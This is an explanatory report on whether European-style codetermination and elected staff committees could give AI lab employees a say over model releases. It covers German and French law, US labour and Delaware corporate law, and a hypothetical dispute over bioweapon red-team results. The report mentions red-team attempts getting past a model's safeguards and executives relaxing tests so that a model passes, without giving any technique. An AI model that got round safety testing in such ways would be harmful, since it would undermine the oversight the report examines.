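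Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy also examined ten major codetermination reforms, using data on 14 European democracies from 1960 to 2019. They found no significant effect on the growth of wages, productivity or GDP per person, but national data are too noisy to rule out moderate effects. Jäger and Schoefer add that a 2025 study of large French companies, which had to add worker directors from 2015, found similar results. French labour relations are much more hostile than German ones, so the mild effects do not seem to depend on a cooperative culture.

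Jäger and Schoefer offer three explanations for the small effects. The law gives workers little formal power, since shareholders can nearly always outvote them. Many European workplaces already involve staff informally. Industry-wide wage bargaining and strong labour laws may also already solve problems that worker directors could otherwise address. An American lab has neither industry-wide bargaining nor strong labour laws, so the effects there, good or bad, might be larger.

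The German study's findings also apply more to small companies than large ones, since fewer than 10% of its firms grew past 500 employees. It compared firms where worker representatives held a third of the board seats with firms where they held none. Its results therefore cannot show what would happen at a lab with 4,000 employees where they held half the seats. The study also did not measure the separate effect of works councils.

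These studies are good evidence that a lab could give staff a minority of board seats without driving away investors, but they do not show that its models would be any safer, because none of them measured product safety or harm to people outside the company. Volkswagen is a reason for caution, because workers held half the seats on its supervisory board while the company sold diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. The worker directors may not have known about the software, but having them on the board did not prevent the harm.

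Worker directors also have reasons to favour growth. They answer to employees who want secure, well-paid jobs, and delaying a profitable model could put those jobs at risk. Staff can therefore have a financial interest in a fast release even if they own no stock.

### The French committee

France relies mainly on a single elected body, the social and economic committee (CSE in French). A company must have one once it has employed at least 11 people for 12 consecutive months, according to Business France's *The Social and Economic Committee (CSE)*. Unlike in Germany, the employer must organise the election. Elections normally take place every four years, and a company with 11 to 20 employees elects one member and one alternate, as Service-Public's *CSE elections in companies with 11 or more employees* explains. If nobody stands, the employer records this in a "report of deficiency" and the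 company has no committee.

The committee has more powers in larger companies. In the smallest firms it mainly passes on complaints and deals with health and safety. From 50 employees, management must also consult it on the company's organisation and general running, including the introduction of new technology. Management can reject the committee's opinion but must wait for it before acting, and courts have enforced this requirement in cases involving AI.

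One company consulted its committee on a plan to introduce several AI applications but began using some of them before the consultation was over. The company argued that this was only a pilot. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, disagreed because staff had been using some of the tools for months. The court suspended the tools until the consultation was complete. The law firm CMS discusses the ruling in *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, and its *Intelligence artificielle* describes similar cases that committees have brought in several courts.

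Another judge went further and ruled that AI clearly counts as a "new technology" under the French Labour Code. CMS's *L’IA suspendue* describes this as the first ruling to apply the term expressly to an AI tool. The judge also found that the tool affected employees' working conditions. As in Germany, these cases concerned software that companies used on or with their own staff, not products they sold.

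Unlike a German works council, the French committee has a place at board meetings. In companies with at least 50 employees, the Labour Code lets committee delegates, usually two, attend meetings of the board of directors or supervisory board. They receive the same documents as the directors and can speak, but they cannot vote. They can also submit requests, and the board must give a reasoned reply. In a simplified joint-stock company, a flexible form popular with French start-ups, the articles of association specify the body where delegates exercise these rights.

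A delegate worried about a model could therefore object before the directors decided on it, but only if executives brought the decision to the board. An ordinary shareholder normally cannot object at that stage.

Large French companies must also have employee directors, who can vote. In an example from *Démocratiser la gouvernance des entreprises*, a French research paper, a board with ten other members must add two employee directors, who then hold 17% of the votes. Most employee directors belong to a union, and many have already represented staff in other roles, so they have experience negotiating with management.

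### Mistral AI and the American labs' offices

Mistral AI, the Paris company that makes the assistant Le Chat, is probably the most important AI developer under these French rules. Welcome to the Jungle's undated company profile, *Mistral Ai*, lists more than 280 employees in France, Britain, the United States, Germany and Singapore. The company had the 50 employees in France needed for full consultation rights unless fewer than a fifth of them worked there.

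Mistral very likely has a committee (CSE), but this is not confirmed. In its job advertisement *Labour Legal Counsel*, Mistral AI sought a lawyer to advise on "CSE and associated employee representative bodies". That suggests a committee already exists, though a company would also need this advice to organise its first election. The lawyer would also help with employee stock plans, since Mistral offers its staff equity.

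It is unclear whether staff at the French or German offices of OpenAI and Anthropic have elected worker bodies. A French subsidiary has to hold an election once it has had 11 employees for a year. A German office needs only five employees to elect a council, but they have to want one and organise the vote.

A German office may also need its own managers before its staff can elect a works council. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes a March 2025 ruling by a court in Cologne that a delivery area without its own management could not elect one, because instructions from an app did not amount to local management. A court in Schleswig-Holstein had reached a similar conclusion the year before. An American lab could try the same argument if all its engineers in Munich reported to managers in San Francisco. That argument would be much harder to make if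 the office had a local head who hired and supervised staff.

### Why local rights may not reach headquarters

Suppose an American lab employs 200 engineers through a German subsidiary, and they elect a works council. The parent company in San Francisco then decides to release a model that many of them think is unsafe. The council's rights are against the German employer, which did not make the decision and cannot reverse it. The subsidiary's managers might know no more about the release than the council does.

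Worker seats on the German subsidiary's board would not solve this problem. With 200 employees, the subsidiary would be too small for the law to require worker directors. Even if it had 3,000, those directors would supervise only the managers of the German business, while the parent's board in the United States would still choose the parent's chief executive and approve its strategy.

The parent may also control the equity. If it grants stock directly to employees in Germany, the local employer may have little to negotiate over. The works council would still have a say in matters the subsidiary controls, such as dismissals or monitoring in the German office. That could make it safer for an engineer there to criticise the release, even though the council could not stop it.

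EU law provides for European Works Councils in companies with at least 1,000 employees, including at least 150 in each of two member states. Google meets these thresholds, but smaller labs may not, and employees in Britain do not count towards them. The councils meet top management once a year and have the right to be informed and consulted, but they cannot block decisions.

The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, set up by Spain's government, considers a right to be consulted inadequate. *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, the committee's paper, proposes that a company should need majorities of both its board and its European Works Council before it introduces AI that affects employees' work. This would give the council a veto, but only over AI in the workplace, so an American lab could still sell a new model without the council's consent.

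Mistral's staff would be better placed because the company is headquartered in Paris. A committee there could deal directly with the executives who decide when to release a model, and its delegates could attend the governing body's meetings. The executives could still release the model over the committee's objections.

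## The proposal for worker-run committees at AI labs

American law does not require AI labs to have anything like a German works council, but a lab could choose to set up an elected staff body. *Shared Code*, an October 2024 essay by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein for the Collective Intelligence Project, suggests that worker-run committees at OpenAI and Anthropic could have more say over decisions that managers usually make, but gives no detailed plan. A lab adopting the idea would have to decide who votes, what the committee sees and what it can stop, and would have to avoid creating the kind of staff committee that a 1935 law bans.

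### What the essay proposes

According to TIME, Siddarth co-founded the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project with Saffron Huang to work on ways for ordinary people to have a say in technologies like AI. The project had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on democratic methods. In *Democratizing AI*, a short note about the essay, Schneider described the next step as "bringing democracy into companies themselves".

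The essay starts from the fact that vested equity often gives lab employees no formal say. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic have "unique structures that could allow for intermediary worker-run committees", but doesn't explain which features would help. The phrase "unique structures" probably refers to the fact that neither company's board answered only to investors, which is still true.

The proposal's one firm design recommendation is that the system should include as many kinds of workers as possible, "from elite engineers to QA and support staff". (QA, or quality assurance, staff test products for faults.) It presents its recommendations overall as "starting points for experimentation".

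The proposal's evidence is thin. It predicted that Ginkgo's employees would gain control of the company's board over time, which has not happened, and the German studies behind its praise of codetermination did not measure product safety. It also mentions that Microsoft celebrated its work with German customers that have works councils. But Microsoft has a commercial reason to praise its customers, and those councils deal with AI that a company uses rather than models it sells.

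The law professor Kate Andrias made a better argument in a May 2026 opinion piece, *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too*. She wrote that the people closest to AI's development can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can.

### Who votes and who serves

The hardest question about the electorate is whether to include contractors. Andrias points out that companies build AI through chains of engineers, data annotators, content moderators and vendors spread across many firms. An annotator who rates a model's answers might notice that the lab is rushing its safety checks, but may work for a supplier in another country. The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work wants large companies to identify every worker in their supply chains, with the aim of including them in the body that represents staff.

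If every contractor had an equal vote, contractors could outvote the employees. Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees and 12,000 contractors, many of whom work on its models for only a few weeks. The contractors would have 75% of the votes and could fill every seat on the committee. A committee of nine could instead reserve two seats for contractors with at least six months' work, two for support and office staff, and five for technical staff.

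Senior managers should probably not vote or stand in committee elections, because the committee would review their decisions. A lab could exclude people who can hire and fire or who approve releases. Excluding everyone who supervises a colleague would remove many of the researchers who best understand the models.

Elections favour well-known researchers, who may also own the most stock. Choosing members by lot would avoid that, but some of those chosen would have no interest in the job. The lab could also train a pool of volunteers and draw a panel from it for each dispute, much as courts choose juries.

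The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024) proposes that workers elect "AI impact monitors" wherever employers use AI to watch or manage them. These monitors would have no power over what an AI lab sells, but the role would suit a lab because monitors would receive paid time for training and would not have to be co-workers. A lab's staff could therefore elect an outside safety expert who owned none of its stock.

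Committee members would also need protection, because most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. A lab would have to promise in a contract not to fire members for their committee work, and to let their stock keep vesting during any dispute over a dismissal.

### What the committee could see and decide

For a model release, committee members would need the test results themselves, the known failures and the reasons for any shortened tests. A summary from the executives who want to launch would not be enough. Members would also need this information early, because the company could easily dismiss an objection made the day before a launch as too late.

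Safety rules take longer to write, which leaves more time for consultation. If changes to them needed the committee's consent, executives could not relax a testing requirement just because a model was about to fail it. Google did not need its staff's consent when it dropped its promises about weapons in 2025.

Military contracts would be the hardest to supervise, because much of the work is secret. Committee members without security clearances could not check how an army used a model, but they could give an opinion on whether the lab should accept classified work and on what terms. In April 2026, Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They wrote that this was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with harms such as mass surveillance.

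A committee could have different powers over different subjects. For example, it might advise on contracts, delay releases and veto changes to the safety rules.

| Power | What the committee can do | What management can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | Give a written opinion and get a written reply | Go ahead after replying |
| Delay | Postpone a decision for a fixed time | Go ahead when the time runs out |
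| Veto | Refuse consent | Change the plan or persuade the committee |
| Name a director | Put someone on the board | Win a vote if most other directors agree |

### A disputed release

A hypothetical lab worth $500 billion plans to release a model on June 1. In early May, its specialists try 200 times to get the model to help with a biological weapon, and succeed six times (3%). Engineers add a filter. The specialists have time for only 50 more attempts before the launch, and none succeeds. The executives consider the problem solved, but several testers want to make another 300 attempts, which would take 20 working days at 15 a day.

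The testers have good reason to be unsure. If the filter had done nothing and each attempt still had a 3% chance of success, there would be about a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) that all 50 attempts failed. For 300 attempts, the chance would be about 1 in 9,000 (0.97³⁰⁰).

In the first case, the committee can only advise. It reads the results, hears both sides and votes six to three for more testing. The executives reply that they will watch closely for misuse, and they release the model on June 1. The committee doesn't get the extra testing, but the directors now have a written objection that includes the 22% figure, and any of them can ask the executives about it. The objection could also help the directors if someone later sued them. If they had read it and rejected it for a stated reason, they could show that they had made an informed decision.

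Now suppose that six of the nine members can delay a release for up to four weeks. The same vote postpones the launch, and the testers complete their 300 attempts. If about nine attempts succeed, the filter has probably done little, and the executives must decide whether to release a model they know to be unsafe in this respect. If none succeeds, the case for waiting is much weaker. The executives still make the final decision, but they have much better evidence.

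If the model would have earned $10 million a day, the delay puts off $280 million of revenue. The lab could lose more if customers went to a rival in the meantime.

Executives might try to weaken the committee's power to delay a model by giving members incomplete results, so that their time ran out before they saw the important ones. The committee's time should therefore start only when members have all the results. The rules should also prevent repeated renewals, which would turn a delay into a veto. One delay per model would be a reasonable limit, unless new evidence appeared. Executives would then have a reason to start the tests earlier next time.

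### The ban on company-run staff committees

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars private employers from dominating a "labor organization", interfering with how it is formed or run, or giving it financial or other support. The term covers any committee in which employees take part and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or working conditions, even if it has no officers, members' dues or written rules.

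Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up compliant committees to keep real unions out. When the Greyhound bus company created one in 1933, the manager in charge wrote that it should pick employees who "will not be radical". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the act, recounted this history in *Electromation, Inc.* (1992), the leading decision on staff committees.

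Electromation made electrical parts and had about 200 employees and no union. It changed its attendance bonuses to save money, and 68 employees signed a petition against the change. In early 1989 the company's president proposed "action committees" on subjects such as absence and pay, each with six employees and one or two managers. The company decided the committees' subjects, goals and size, and employees signed up to join. One committee proposed a new attendance bonus, which the company's controller rejected as too expensive. Its members wrote a cheaper version, but before the president saw it, the Teamsters asked Electromation to recognise their union, and the company stopped taking part in the committees.

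The board ruled that the committees were illegal labour organisations dominated by the company. They were "dealing with" the employer because employees made proposals and managers considered them. A suggestion box or a brainstorming session would not have counted as dealing. Electromation dominated the committees because it had created them and decided their structure and purpose. The company did not know about the union drive when it set them up, but the board held that a violation does not require hostility to unions.

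A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1994, in an opinion by Judge Will. In the 1997 case *National Labor Relations Board v. Webcor Packaging Inc*, a packaging company argued that its plant council was a model of cooperation and deserved praise. The company had adopted several of the council's proposals, but the council was also illegal. FindLaw's *Employee Participation Programs Put Employers At Risk* reports that Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, and William Gould, a former chairman of the NLRB, criticised the board's approach. Congress passed a bill in 1996 to loosen the ban, but President Bill Clinton vetoed it.

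A lab committee that dealt only with model releases would probably be legal, because a release is not a matter of pay, hours or working conditions. But the committee could easily end up dealing with those subjects too. Testers might complain about their workload before a launch or ask for protection from retaliation, and engineers might want a right to refuse military projects. If the committee took up these issues with management, it could become a labour organisation.

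The lab could reduce the risk by letting employees design the committee. Under the *Electromation* decision, a company may suggest that staff form a committee, and it does not dominate the committee if employees decide its structure. Paying for the committee is riskier. An employer may let staff confer with management during working hours without losing pay, but a budget for the committee's own lawyers or experts could count as illegal support. German employers, by contrast, must pay for a works council's AI expert.

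Committees with real management power are also exempt. In *Crown Cork & Seal Co* (2001), the NLRB considered a Texas aluminium can factory where all of the about 150 employees belonged to production teams. The teams could stop the production lines without a manager's approval. If members feared that scratched cans had gone out, they could call the customer and turn the delivery around. Other committees recommended changes to plant policy, and the plant manager could not recall ever overruling the main committee. The board found that the teams and committees did not deal with management, because within their areas they "are management".

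If a committee covers working conditions, giving it real power to decide may therefore be legally safer than asking for its advice. NCEO's *Labor Relations Board Clarifies Employee Involvement Rules* (2001), from a centre that studies employee ownership, concluded that the usual staff committees at employee-owned companies should be safe. It also described teams that can only make recommendations as acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with *Electromation*, where the committees could only make proposals. A later law review comment, *In Name Only*, criticised the *Crown Cork* test as imprecise and suggested limiting it to schemes as comprehensive as the one in that case. Under that limit, a lab that added one committee to an ordinary chain of command might not qualify.

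Giving the committee real power could also take away some of its members' rights. The act does not protect supervisors, and the Supreme Court held in 1974 that it does not protect "managerial employees" either. In 1980 the court ruled that professors at Yeshiva University were managerial employees because they largely controlled academic policy. Researchers who could delay a model might count as managerial employees for the same reason. They could still serve on the committee, but the act would not protect them if the lab punished them for joining a union or a collective protest. The board did not decide in *Crown Cork* whether the committee members were supervisors.

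The legal risk to a lab is modest, since the usual remedy is an order to disband the committee. The staff would lose more, because a committee that had taken years to build trust might be disbanded for having once negotiated over bonuses. An employee or a rival union could bring the complaint.

### Where the committee could get its authority

If executives created a committee by memo, they could abolish it the same way. To survive a serious disagreement, the committee would need a basis that executives could not remove on their own.

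A worker-run committee could not simply be a committee of the board, because Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows only directors to sit on board committees. The board can let other people make some decisions for the company, but its own legal authority limits how much power it can delegate, and it can normally take that power back.

The charter offers the strongest basis for a committee, because it can transfer some of the board's powers to other people. At Anthropic, however, the founders could block the necessary charter amendment. The law also transfers the board's duties along with its powers. Committee members who could veto a release might therefore have to balance profit against the public benefit, as directors do. Stockholders might also be able to sue them, so few engineers would volunteer unless the lab insured them.

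A contract would be easier to arrange because the board can sign one without a stockholder vote. The Delaware Code lets a company agree with its stockholders that it will not take a specified action until certain "persons or bodies" consent, and a staff committee could be one of them. The contract cannot contradict the charter, and the other party must be a current or future stockholder acting in that capacity.

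The investment bank Moelis gave its founder and chief executive this kind of power just before it went public. The company needed his advance approval for 18 kinds of action, according to a 2026 opinion from the Delaware Courts. A judge struck these terms down in 2024, and Delaware's legislature responded that year by expressly allowing such contracts. In January 2026 the state's supreme court reversed the judge's decision because the stockholder had waited nearly nine years to sue, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* adds that the court did not decide whether the terms unlawfully restricted the board. A new contract would rely on the 2024 law, which does not reserve such vetoes for chief executives.

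If one employee signed for everyone, management could persuade that person to give up the right. It would be safer to issue a single share to a small company that the committee controls, and make the contract with that company. Anthropic's founders and its trust already each hold power through a single share. The Collective Intelligence Project essay describes a similar "golden share" that lets an outside organisation stop a company from violating its mission in specified ways.

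Anthropic's trust could also give staff a role in choosing directors. It could agree to consult an elected committee before filling its four board seats, or to fill one of them from the committee's list of candidates. This would not let staff stop a release, since the trust cannot do that itself.

OpenAI already has a body that can stop a model's release, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but it has no known staff of its own. If the Foundation gave an elected staff committee the right to see test results and report to it directly, employees would gain real influence without a new veto. This would also fit the essay's word "intermediary", because the staff committee would stand between the people who test the models and the people who can stop their release.

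### Directors, unions and public councils

Some American politicians would rather put employee representatives on the board. Two bills proposed this in 2018, but neither became law. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Senator Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act would have let them elect a third of the directors at listed companies.

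In a February 2026 report, the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work proposed that workers hold a third of the board seats in companies with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. These seats would give employees a say in the company's products and services, which the committee's proposed veto over workplace AI would not. At an AI lab, worker directors could therefore object to a model.

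A Delaware lab could give staff a formal say in board decisions under existing law. Its charter can let a class of stock held by staff elect a director, and can give that director extra votes on chosen subjects. On a board of seven, a staff director would normally have one vote out of seven, but with three votes on model releases would have three out of nine on that subject. At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to approve a share class with this right.

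An employee director can vote on the company's strategy and on who runs it, which a committee normally cannot do. But the board might never vote on a particular release, and the director usually could not tell colleagues what happened in its meetings. A single employee among experienced executives and investors might also find it hard to keep objecting. A committee could choose the director and support them with research.

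Andrias prefers unions. A union belongs to its members, so management cannot abolish it when the two sides disagree, and its members can threaten to strike, which gives it leverage that a committee lacks. She points to the Hollywood writers and actors who won rules on how studios could use AI through strikes and bargaining. But only 1.3% of American workers in professional and technical services belong to a union, and employers can delay recognition for months or years.

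American law also gives unions little formal say over products. Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, and releasing a model is probably even further outside what it must bargain over. The duty also covers only a company's own employees, which leaves out most workers in the supply chain. A voluntary committee could include contractors and discuss releases from the start. But where employees already have a union, the company could not use a committee to bypass it.

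The Collective Intelligence Project essay also proposes a public council with a rotating membership of experts and ordinary people. The council might hold a seat on the company's board, or advise the company under a contract like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews Meta's content decisions. Separate "evaluation juries" of experts would score how serious particular test results were. The essay proposes involving outsiders because some decisions about AI affect too many people to leave to a small group of employees.

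Outsiders don't own the company's stock or answer to its managers, but they would find it harder than staff would to tell whether the company had shown them everything. In the hypothetical release, the testers are the best judges of whether 50 attempts are enough, but they have no special authority to decide what risk of a biological attack the public should accept. A lab could let its staff committee delay the launch and send the question of acceptable risk to an outside jury.

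### Would staff use the power well?

The essay concedes that employees may lack the information they need and cannot always be relied on to act in the public interest, especially when a few elite employees stand to gain large rewards.

How much the money matters depends on how a delay affects the share price. Suppose a committee member at the hypothetical lab owns $5 million of its stock. The $280 million of postponed revenue is 0.056% of the company's value, so even if the lab never recovered any of it, the member's share of the loss would be about $2,800. But if investors feared that the lab was falling behind and the price fell by 5%, the member would lose $250,000, which could easily affect their vote.

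But a power to delay can only slow a release. A committee whose members wanted a quick launch would never use it, and the model would come out when management had planned. The greater danger is that the company would cite the committee's silence as proof that staff thought the model was safe. A veto over the safety rules carries more risk, because members could use it to block stricter rules as well as weaker ones. The lab could limit that veto to changes that weaken the rules.

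Lowering the number of votes needed for a delay would also help. If four of nine members were enough, members with large holdings could not block a warning unless they filled six seats. The lower threshold would, however, lead to more false alarms.

Employees lack information partly because labs do not share it with them, and a committee with a right to see test results would be better able to judge them. Even with access, a member who works on billing software might be unable to evaluate a biological test without training and independent advice. Executives would also still know more about rivals' plans and talks with governments, and could use that knowledge to win arguments.

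The charge that lab employees are a small elite is harder to answer. Opening the vote to support staff and contractors would bring in people with different incomes and experience, but they would still depend on the industry for work. A staff committee is more representative than the handful of executives who decide now, which is a good reason to prefer it to the current arrangement but little reason to choose it over a public council.

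Executives would also worry about leaks. Members could do their job without seeing the model's code or the exact instructions that got past its safeguards, and many employees who run the tests already see more than members would need to. The lab could ask members to keep secrets as long as they remained free to report dangers to the authorities. Members at a listed company could avoid insider trading by arranging in advance to sell their shares on fixed dates, which would also reduce their financial stake in the next launch. If the company accused a member of leaking, someone outside management should decide the case so that executives couldn't use the accusation to remove a critic.

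Some decisions can't wait four weeks. If attackers have found a flaw in a public model, delaying the fix would make people less safe. The rules could exempt such fixes, and let any other release go ahead if the committee did not respond by a deadline.

Competition is a harder case. Executives may say that a rival is about to release a less careful model and that their own must come out first. If they could declare an emergency themselves, they could avoid almost every delay, since an AI lab nearly always has a rival close behind it. Directors who do not work for the company could make the decision instead, and be required to give the committee their reasons in writing.
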